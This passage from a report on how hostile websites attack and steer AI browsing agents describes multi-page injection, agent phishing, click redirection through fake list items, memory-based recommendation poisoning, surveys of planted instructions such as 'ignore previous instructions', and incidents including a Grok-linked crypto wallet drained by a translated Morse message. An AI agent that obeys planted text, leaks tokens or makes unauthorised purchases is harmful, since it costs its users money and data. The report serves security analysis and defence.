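1. Text on the first page claims that the usual route has moved, and directs the agent towards the second.
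2. The second page presents the attacker's task as something the agent must complete before the user's. It asks only for a few more clicks.
3. The third page tells the agent to carry out the attacker's task, come back and continue where it left off.

By the time the agent reaches the harmful request, it has already followed two harmless ones. Liu and colleagues found that the further agents go along a path, the more likely they are to continue, even if the path is wrong. They also become quicker to doubt a correct path.

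The main test used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus on tasks that took ten clicks. The attacker's goals came from WASP, and one was to create an access token for the user's GitLab account and send it to another site. WebTrap fully achieved the GitLab goals in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 14 for the strongest single-page attack on those goals. It fully achieved the Reddit goals in 14 of 18 runs, compared with three for the same single-page attack.

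WebTrap was harder to notice. Over three rounds of these long tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's in 48% of runs, compared with 17% for the best single-page attack.

Other models were harder to hijack. The table shows one run of each of the 24 long GitLab tasks.

| Model | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 16 | 18 |
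| GPT-4.1 mini | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4 | 4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini usually didn't finish the user's task. This would have given users good reason to check what had happened, so the attack was much easier to notice. The three models below DeepSeek in the table are all small and inexpensive, so the results may not apply to the strongest agents.

WebTrap's website is further from the real web than TRAP's copies. A language model wrote its pages, which describe a fictional travel company, and each page links to at most two new ones. The agents weren't allowed to search or type in an address. WebTrap also reduced the GitLab and Reddit operations to a series of clicks, so that an agent wouldn't count as safe merely because it couldn't fill in a form.

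The attacker also has unusual access for a third party. In Liu and colleagues' example, the first piece of text is on the travel site's home page, which customers can't normally edit. A public code repository is a more convincing setting, since outsiders can propose changes to several of its files and coding agents read those files in a fairly predictable order.

### LoginTrap: phishing an agent

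In phishing, a criminal copies a trusted website and asks visitors to log in. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack on agents. The attacker controls both the copied page and the login page, but doesn't know what the user has asked the agent to do or which model the agent uses.

The researchers copied 80 web pages for travel, shopping, entertainment, information and other services, and added a pop-up to each. A language model wrote the pop-up's text to suit the page and explain why the visitor should log in. Another program tested the text on two models and rewrote it if it didn't fool them. An agent that clicked reached a form asking for sensitive information.

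Guo and colleagues then gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on these pages. They ran the open-source agent Browser Use with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents clicked through to the login page in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86%. This 86% is a rate of completed attacks and is unrelated to WASP's 86%. On every page, the attack succeeded against each model at least once in nine attempts.

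The attack also worked on two other agents, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. With GPT-4o as the model in all three, the average success rate was 79%.

Agents that were better at finishing tasks seemed more vulnerable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the form most consistently once they had opened it, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it incomplete or returned to the original task. All four mostly acted as if they needed to log in, which is understandable because real sites often require it.

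These rates probably overstate the danger to a typical user. The researchers supplied invented personal information as background to each task, so the agents already had it. An agent can't type in a password it never receives, and a password manager normally wouldn't fill one in at an unfamiliar address.

The copied pages were realistic because they kept the text and layout of real ones. They ran on the researchers' own machines, and the agents started their tasks on them. A real phisher would first have to get the agent to visit the fake site, for example through a search result or a link in a review, and get past any phishing warnings in the browser. LoginTrap measures what happens once the agent has reached the fake site.

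### Agent Data Injection: redirecting a click

Agents can make a harmful click without following any planted order. Choi and colleagues call their attack agent data injection. The model continues with the user's task, but it works from false data. In terms of the earlier formula, it treats the attacker's text A as trusted data:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

The attacker is a third party who posts a product review on an honest shop's website. The attack exploits the way many agents read pages:

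1. The agent's software turns the page into a list and gives each item a number. It keeps a private record of which number belongs to which real button.
2. The attacker's review contains text that looks like another item on the list: a button for reading more reviews. It carries the number of the real "Buy Now" button, which the attacker can predict because the software numbers items in order.
3. The user asks the agent to summarise the reviews. The model takes the fake item for a real button and asks the software to click on that number.
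4. The software looks up the number in its private record and clicks "Buy Now".

A conventional program follows exact rules about where each item begins and ends, so it would recognise the fake item as part of the review, whereas a model relies on how the text looks. In some tests, Choi and colleagues used the wrong kind of bracket in the fake item, and GPT-5.2 still accepted it in 20% to 53% of cases.

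They tested six models on imitation page data of this kind.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% |

Training an agent to resist planted orders offers little protection against data injection, because there is no order to recognise. Data injection succeeded 49% of the time against the GPT-5.2 agent in the simulated services, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injections.

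Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to real use, because Choi and colleagues also attacked shipped products. They redirected clicks in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, in Google's Antigravity (a coding agent that can also browse) and in Nanobrowser, an open-source web agent. So the attack can work on those products, but the success rates in the table come from tests of the models alone.

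The Claude extension asked its user for permission to click, but didn't specify what it would click or why. The user therefore couldn't tell the purchase from a harmless click.

The attack failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which labels page elements with random codes that a reviewer can't predict. Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to the companies before publishing. Anthropic and Google acknowledged them, as did OpenAI, whose coding agent had a related flaw. Nanobrowser had not replied.

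## How can a site sway an agent's choices without giving it orders?

A site can change what an agent picks through things that every shop controls: the wording of a description, the order of the products, the badges and reviews, and the options already ticked at checkout. None of these gives the agent an order. (In "AI Agent Traps", slanted wording of this kind comes under semantic manipulation.)

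An agent choosing between products gets most of its information from the page. Every shop therefore influences agents to some extent, even if it has never thought about them, and some sellers now do so deliberately.

### From search engines to generative engines

For decades, site owners have adapted their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimisation (SEO). Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the equivalent for AI systems that read several pages and write a single answer. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023). They rewrote web sources in several ways and measured how prominently each source then featured in the answer. Their methods raised a source's visibility by up to 40%, though the best method depended on the question's subject.

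Companies now sell GEO services, but *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, concludes that commercial claims go beyond the evidence. In most tests, researchers gave the rewritten text directly to a model or used a search system they had built.

For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published test pages on the open web. They invented 80 brands, each with six versions of one product. All six had the same specifications and almost the same price. One version had a plain description and plain reviews, and the researchers rewrote the text of each of the other five with a different GEO method. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the six pages and rank the products. They also gave the text directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows how often each version came first. Chance alone would put each version first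 16.7% of the time.

| Version | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain original | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| CORE | 76.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 2.6% |
| E-GEO | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 41.0% |
| Statistics Addition | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| Two other methods together | 6.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 10.3% |

CORE, the clear winner on the three live services, adds text to a product's description, asks a model to rank the product against its rivals, and revises the text until the product moves up. With Claude, the same text usually came last, so a seller who tunes a page for ChatGPT could lose customers who shop with Claude.

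The size of CORE's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Before the test, the researchers had revised CORE's losing entries using ChatGPT's own rankings. Gemini's results also varied a lot between runs. With equal prices and shuffled links, CORE came first for 82.5% of brands, but in two runs with fixed orders it came first for only 23.8% and 28.8%. CORE was listed last in one of those orders and first in the other, so position alone can't easily explain both low results.

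All five methods also rewrote the customer reviews, which an honest seller can't do. The researchers supplied the links, so the test doesn't show whether the services would have found the pages themselves.

### What shopping agents prefer

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to measure which features of a page affect an agent's choice. Each page showed eight products. Between trials, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because of this randomization, any consistent difference in how often agents choose products with a badge must come from the badge and not from the quality of the products.

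They then fitted a statistical model that gives each product a score. If a change adds β to a product's score, its chance of being chosen goes from p to:

p × e^β ÷ (1 − p + p × e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge had a β of 1.06, which multiplies the odds that the agent chooses a product by about 2.9. A product chosen 10% of the time without the badge would be chosen 24.3% of the time with it. The table shows the same calculation for other changes and models, starting from 10% in each case.

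| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating up by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A product's position mattered as much as its badges. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

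Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence sways a model's choice between products, expressed as a share of the price. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, calling a pair of headphones a best-seller with over 10,000 buyers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8%. For Claude Sonnet, the same sentences were worth only 1.8% and 1.6%.

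Measuring a sentence's effect by the price increase that cancels it reveals differences that a choice between equally priced products would miss. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product labelled "only a few left" 95% of the time, but a price increase of just 1.6% cancelled the effect. The percentages are rough because the researchers used only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. If price has little influence on a model's choices, any sentence will seem to have a large effect by this measure. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the "best-seller" at more than twice the price.

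### False claims and fast replies

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents exchange messages with agents for restaurants and contractors. Some businesses used fake awards, fake reviews or scare stories about their rivals. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and especially Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly resisted these claims, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent more money to the businesses making them.

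Every model, however, favoured the first business to make an offer. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, and in most conditions third offers almost never won. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted false claims, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business dealing with such an agent would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

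### Do newer models choose better?

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. When Allouah and colleagues offered identical products and cut the price of one by 10%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one 32.5% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 always picked it. Extra reasoning also helps. In 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to low reasoning effort.

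Agents still show these preferences. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the same team as Allouah, later reported results for models including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A product's position still affected the agents' choices, though the effect varied by model. Platform endorsements still helped a product, while "sponsored" labels hurt it.

A model update can also change what an agent buys without its user noticing. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, the model went from avoiding products in the top row to preferring them. One Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share, although only the order of the products in the shop had changed.

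### A worked example: rewriting one description

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller gains by having an AI rewrite a product's title. For a desk mat from the brand Aothia, the AI replaced a long, repetitive title with a shorter one that put the size, material, and non-slip and waterproof surface near the front. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the mat's market share rose by 21.8 percentage points.

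Suppose a shop sells two equally good desk mats at the same price, and agents choose each 500 times in 1,000 purchases. One seller then rewrites its mat's title. If the published effects carried over unchanged, that seller's sales would be as follows.

| Buying agent | Sales with the average effect | Sales with the desk-mat effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 556 | 718 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 527 | 553 |
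| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 548 | 520 |

If the effect found with GPT-4.1 holds, a desk mat with a rewritten title outsells an otherwise equal one by 718 to 282. But the desk mat was an unusually good case. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, and neither did this one with Gemini. The real test had eight products on the page, so the effect with two could be larger or smaller. If the other seller also rewrote its title, some of the gain would probably disappear.

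### Manipulative interface design

Dark patterns are page designs meant to trick visitors into doing something that benefits whoever put them there. For example, someone buying flowers may pay for premium shipping because the shop has already ticked the box. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) points out that both advertisers and site owners can use dark patterns.

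Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested six agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks from real websites, all containing dark patterns that could be avoided. On the generated tasks, the dark patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people. On the same pages without dark patterns, the agents completed almost every task.

| Type of trick | Example | Worked on agents | Worked on people |
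|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Making cancellation difficult | 86–100% | 44% |
| Social proof | Dubious reviews or viewer counts | 60–94% | 18% |
| Urgency | Countdown timers | 50–88% | 23% |
| Sneaking | Extras already in the basket | 50–86% | 55% |
| Forced action | Demanding an unnecessary account | 46–72% | 34% |
| Misdirection | Confusing questions | 47–66% | 23% |

Agents were furthest behind people on social proof. The best agent was slightly better than people at spotting extras in the basket, which more than half of the people missed. The researchers had made the generated tasks harder based on an agent's attempts at them, which may have put agents at a disadvantage, but the results on tasks from real websites were similar.

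Recognising a trick didn't always stop an agent from falling for it. One agent identified a question about data sharing as a deceptive double negative, worked out what it meant, and still chose the wrong answer. Adding a warning about dark patterns to GPT-4o's instructions lowered the patterns' success rate only from 79% to 60%.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. In one family of models, the tricks worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest model and 73.7% on the largest. But the smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks. In about half its runs it neither finished the task nor fell for the trick, so it may often have failed before the trick could work. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents on manipulative platforms, however, found that larger models were more faithful to their users. It is therefore unclear whether a stronger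 model makes this problem better or worse.

### Recommendation poisoning

Some companies try to influence an assistant before its user starts shopping. Microsoft (2026) calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and describes how it works:

1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in.
2. The request asks for a summary of the page, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
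3. When the user clicks, the assistant receives the whole request as if the user had typed it.
4. If the assistant saves the instruction in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

The button does contain an order, so this is a form of prompt injection. But the order leaves the agent with a lasting preference, so the sites it visits later need no planted text. Someone who checks the shop where the agent made a strange choice would find nothing wrong there.

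Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in 60 days of links from email traffic. All 31 were real businesses, including health and finance sites and a security company. Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how often they changed a recommendation. The attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and several methods reported earlier no longer worked. Users can usually review an assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but first they have to suspect something is wrong.

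### Where marketing ends and deception begins

Sellers can argue that they have always written for whoever makes the choice. A desk-mat title that starts with the size and material is easier for people to read too. AI companies decide what their models select for, and a seller who ignores this will lose sales to one who doesn't. On this view, sellers may write for agents as long as what they write is true. Buecheler and colleagues also set truthfulness as the limit.

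Users can object that even a true sentence can cost them money. Buecheler and colleagues described one product with the words "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and a matching product with the equivalent fact that one in ten buyers returns it. GPT-4o preferred the first product until it cost 22.3% more. The user may never see either sentence, especially if the site uses cloaking to show agents different text. A seller can also test hundreds of versions on the same model the user relies on, which no salesperson can do with a human customer.

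*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes that a rewrite should be truthful, keep the original meaning, disclose what it is doing and contain no hidden instructions. The poisoned buttons fail the last two requirements, even if the company is a good source. The Statistics Addition method fails the truthfulness requirement because its prompt allows hypothetical figures. An automated check by Kong and colleagues flagged all 80 descriptions produced with this method for numbers that the product's specifications didn't support, such as an 18% improvement in heat retention.

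The desk-mat title mostly meets the standard. Its one new claim was the word "Large", which the AI that wrote it had recommended including only "if true". But the sentence about nine out of ten buyers could also meet the standard, so the standard doesn't fully address the users' complaint. It seems unreasonable to call that sentence deceptive when a shop could print it on a poster. The better remedy is an agent that recognises that the two sentences state the same fact, and only the agent's developer can provide that.

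Sellers may also benefit from limits on what they can do to agents. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which sellers planted text on their pages to promote their own products and discredit their rivals'. As more sellers did this, AI search assistants recommended all of the products less often.

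## How do hostile websites change the threat model for an agent?

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they can reach, how often they are likely to succeed and what the owner would lose. For someone who browses by hand, the main threats are malicious code, fake login pages and scams. An agent's user must also consider that ordinary text on a page can take over the agent, and that many site owners don't want agents there.

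### What the user can lose

The table covers all three conflicts: sites that defend themselves against agents, sites that steer them, and attacks on the user.

| Loss | Who causes it | What they need | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of service | Site | A way to recognise the agent | Often |
| Biased choices | Site or seller | Control of wording, order or badges | Probably on most shopping trips |
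| Wasted computation | Site | A maze, or text asking for endless output | Probably rare for an agent with a specific task |
| False information | Site or third party | A decoy page or planted text | Unknown |
| Suspended account or legal liability | Site, after something the agent did | An account in the user's name | Unknown |
| Stolen data or money | Hostile site or third party | An agent that obeys planted text and has access to something valuable | Rare, on current evidence |

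The most frequent losses are mostly small. A refusal usually wastes only a few minutes of the user's time, while a theft could do far more harm than all the refusals in a year.

A suspended account can also be expensive. If an agent breaks a site's rules while signed in as its user, the site can close the account, and the user then loses access even when browsing by hand. Who pays for a hijacked agent's actions is less clear. The Decoder reports that Franklin and colleagues call this an "accountability gap": if a compromised agent commits a financial crime, responsibility could fall on the agent's operator, the model's provider or the owner of the website. (A later section covers the user's own legal exposure.)

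### Why browser rules do not contain an agent

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port number, so a webmail service and a hotel's website have different origins. A script on the hotel's page can't read the user's email, even if both sites are open in the same browser. This is why people can visit an unfamiliar site without first signing out of everything else.

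An agent can carry information across that boundary. Suppose a user is signed in to webmail and asks a local agent to compare some hotels:

1. One hotel's page contains planted text claiming that the agent needs a code from the user's inbox.
2. The agent opens the webmail. The request comes from the user's browser and carries the user's login, so the mail server shows the inbox.
3. The agent reads an email, and its text enters the model's context alongside the hotel's page.
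4. The agent types what it found into a form on the hotel's site.

The browser doesn't intervene, because no script has read another site's data. People often copy codes from emails into web forms, and browsers have to allow it. Le Hegaret compares this way of stealing data to cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a criminal runs malicious code inside someone else's website.

The theft requires a single agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. An agent with no logins or private files gives an attacker little to steal, and one that reads only trusted pages is unlikely to encounter the planted text. The ability to send data out is harder to remove, because even opening a web page sends a request to a server. The address in that request can contain the stolen text, which the attacker's server will record.

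An attacker can also do damage without getting any data out. If the agent can spend money or delete files, the attacker only has to plant text that persuades it to do so. An agent with a stored payment card is therefore at risk even if it can't read anything private.

### How many web pages contain planted instructions

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best estimate of how common planted instructions are on the open web. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and articles about prompt injection. They found planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million.

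Few of the instructions were aimed at an agent's user. The table shows what they seemed to be for, including those found through the two device search engines. Some count towards more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
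| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class the first group as offensive, but much of it consists of instructions to return random numbers or nonsense, which a site owner could easily have written to annoy scrapers. Only 157 instructions in that group were meant to make the AI run a harmful command. Of the 13 meant to extract data, nine targeted the model's system prompt and four targeted other secrets.

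People also copy each other's instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Many instructions stay up for a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. The rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that mostly visits large shops and news sites would probably meet fewer than 8 per million.

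The true number is higher than the count because the search relied on known English phrases and Common Crawl misses most pages behind a login. It also misses cloaked attacks, since a hostile site can show the crawler a harmless page.

Google published its own survey of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and gave the remaining cases to human reviewers. The reviewers found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI away. One site in this last group tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading.

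Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly simple ones that looked like experiments or pranks. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from a very low base.

### What security companies have found

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched data from its own network for malicious instructions and described 12 live cases in a March 2026 report. One page contained instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to delete a database, and a third to write the word "cabbage" five million times.

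The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. It contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad-review system to approve the page. Unit 42 calls this the first such attack it has observed on a live site, but knows of no confirmed case of one working on a real review system.

Unit 42 also grouped the cases by intent. Irrelevant output was the largest group at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2%. The report doesn't give the number of pages behind these percentages, and its text and chart give different figures for the share that tried to get past content moderation (9.5% or 5.5%). The figures show that attempts at theft and sabotage exist, but not how often an agent would encounter one.

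Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more cases, including fraud and attempted theft of access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites and suspects organised tooling, although attackers copying one another could also explain the shared templates.

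These companies sell protection, and their cases can overlap. Unit 42 describes a fake running-shoe site that tried to make agents buy a pair. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* also lists the site and links it to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each pointing to a similar trap. Adding up the companies' cases would therefore count at least one attacker more than once.

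### Pages that agents actually read

A crawl gives every page equal weight, but agents spend much of their time on shared documents, forums and email. *BrowseSafe++*, by researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University, draws on pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers started with about 1.1 million pages that a classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged as suspicious. Three models then classified each page twice, and 58,036 pages were classified as containing an injection at least four times out of six. That is 5.3% of the suspicious pages, and the share of all pages the agent read would be much smaller.

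The final dataset has 32,187 pages with injections from live websites. News sites and blogs account for 36% of them, shared documents for 17%, forums for 15% and checkout pages for 0.2%. An agent is therefore more likely to encounter a hostile instruction while reading an article, document or forum than while making a payment.

These instructions also look more dangerous than the ones in Common Crawl. Of the benchmark's 38,675 pages, 6,887 contain an injection meant to extract data. About a sixth of the benchmark comes from an earlier dataset, but even if all of those pages were among the 6,887, at least 399 of the rest would be live. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 such injections in Common Crawl. Some of the live injections may be tests by security researchers or curious users, and models did most of the labelling. Still, the gap suggests that crawls miss many of the places where attackers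 try to reach agents.

GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, is one of those places. Many projects now use agents to sort problem reports, review proposed changes and run commands. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. They used models to pick out text addressed to AI, then reviewed every remaining case by hand.

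They found 2,281 such texts. Only 43 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items. Two-thirds were messages from projects to their own agents. Another 345 were defensive, such as a note telling agents not to fill in the part of a form meant for a human.

The attackers had chosen their targets carefully. More than half of the attacks were aimed at a project's own agents, including those of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. About one in five named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied how the project worked. In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini command-line tool. It contained a hidden comment for the agent that checks for duplicate reports, with instructions to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

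Some of these attackers may be researchers or bounty hunters. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and the median attacker's account was 2.8 years old. Nakibly and Babo still count those six as attacks, because the services can receive real secrets. They also replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

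Unlike Google, they found no clear rise in attacks. Between June and September, hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled as a share of new reports and proposed changes, but projects' messages to their own agents drove that growth.

### Confirmed losses

The clearest confirmed loss took place on X in May 2026 and involved Grok, an AI chatbot that answers posts, and Bankrbot, an AI trading bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested in posts. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankrbot's operator automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, including Grok's, and that whoever controls the account can also control its wallet.

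The theft reportedly went like this:

1. Grok's wallet received a membership token that gave it wider powers to transfer funds. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the attacker sent the token as a gift.
2. The attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankrbot.
3. The translation was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens to another wallet.
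4. Bankrbot treated the order as coming from the wallet's owner and carried it out.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankrbot's founder says that about 80% of the funds have come back and the rest is in dispute, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 unreturned. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says only that linked funds were "later returned or converted".

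Bankrbot accepted text that a stranger had influenced as permission to spend someone else's money. Hostile websites can exploit the same weakness in web agents. But no web agent visited a hostile page in this case, so we can learn little from it about how often browsing leads to theft.

Zscaler's main case is closer to web browsing, but it has no confirmed victim. The attacker set up a fake documentation page for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. In hidden text, the attacker told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and could pay by card or cryptocurrency. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested, so Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

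Zscaler tested whether the scam could work by sending its own agent to the page with each of 26 models. The agent had a payment tool and no spending limit. Four of the models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama.

Attacks often succeed more easily in laboratory demonstrations. The security company LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game, as Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*.

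Confirmed losses are probably few both because attacks are rare and because detection is poor. A user whose agent finished its task may never suspect that it also sent an email, and cloaking can hide the evidence from anyone who checks the page later. If a stolen password is used in another crime, few victims could trace it to a page their agent read months before.

### Estimating exposure

A simple calculation turns these rates into a risk. If agents open N pages a day, a share h of those pages is hostile, and a share s of the attacks succeeds, the expected number of hijacks is:

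N × h × s

Suppose agents open 50 million pages a day, one page in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of attacks succeed. Agents would then open 5,000 hostile pages and be hijacked 50 times a day. A single user whose agent opens 50 pages a day would have a 0.005% daily risk of a hijack (50 × 0.0001 × 0.01), or about 1.8% over a year.

A company running 1,000 such agents should expect a hijack about every 20 days, even though each user could reasonably consider the risk tiny.

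The 1% success rate is realistic for attackers who reuse old text, because it falls within the range that *BrowseSafe++* reports for unrevised injections. The assumed rate of one hostile page in 10,000 is high compared with the rate in the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues. The table shows how much the result depends on both figures.

| Hostile pages | Attacks that succeed | Hijacks per day in 50 million page views | One user's daily risk over 50 pages |
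|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50 | 0.005% |
| 8 in 1 million | 1% | 4 | 0.0004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% | 1,550 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 4,750 | 0.48% |

The second row uses the crawl's rate for planted instructions of every kind, most of which would only spoil an answer. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to extract data on just 10 pages. At that rate, if 1% of attacks succeeded, 50 million page views a day would lead to one such hijack about every eight months.

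The last two rows use the *BrowseSafe++* success rates for revised text against the most and least resistant agents. They apply only to an attacker who has already found wording that works.

### Why attackers who choose their targets break the estimate

The calculation assumes that agents come across hostile pages by chance. But an attacker can put hostile text where a particular agent is sure to read it. On GitHub, for example, opening an issue can trigger a project's agent to read it. The project's risk from this kind of attack doesn't depend on how many hostile pages there are elsewhere on the web.

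An attacker needs to succeed only once. If they send a company's agent 20 different messages, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

Attackers can also bring agents to their pages. The scammer Zscaler described manipulated search results to reach agents looking for help with one Python library. Few agents would search for it, but those that did would face a far higher risk than the average agent.

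Hijacks also come in clusters, because thousands of users may run the same agent on the same model. If a page with a working injection gets 0.1% of the 50 million daily views, and the attack works 31% of the time, it causes 15,500 hijacks in one day. An average of 50 a day could therefore come from many days with few or no hijacks and an occasional day with thousands. Different agents can also fail on the same tasks. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of the tasks, although the attackers tailored the text to each agent.

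The attacks keep changing. *BrowseSafe++* reports 481 observed combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026. An attack success rate measured on last year's attacks may be too low for this year's.

### Three ways to deploy an agent

The same planted text can be a nuisance to one user and a disaster for another, depending on what the agent can reach.

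| | Reading public pages | Shopping while logged in | Unattended work with company credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | The user's request and public pages | Account, address, orders and perhaps a stored card | Internal files, access tokens and perhaps a command line |
| Likely attackers | Anyone who publishes a page | Sellers, reviewers and fake shops | Anyone who can send it a message or a file |
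| Main losses | False or slanted answers, wasted time | Unwanted purchases, leaked personal details, a suspended account | Stolen keys, altered code or records, leaked customer data |
| Who might notice | The user, if the answer looks odd | The user, at checkout or on a card statement | Possibly nobody for days |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hijack costs $5 when an agent is reading, $200 when it is shopping and $100,000 when it is doing company work. With the same daily risk of 0.005%, the expected loss per agent is $0.00025 a day for reading, $0.01 for shopping and $5 for company work. The real gap is probably wider, because a company's agent is more likely to attract a targeted attack.

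An attacker can take little directly from an agent that reads public pages without any logins, but the agent can still harm its user by giving a false answer. Zscaler found a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling AI systems to recommend it as the official one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake site in one of the tests. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models tested accepted the fake one. A user who followed the bad recommendation could lose money on the fake site after the agent had finished.

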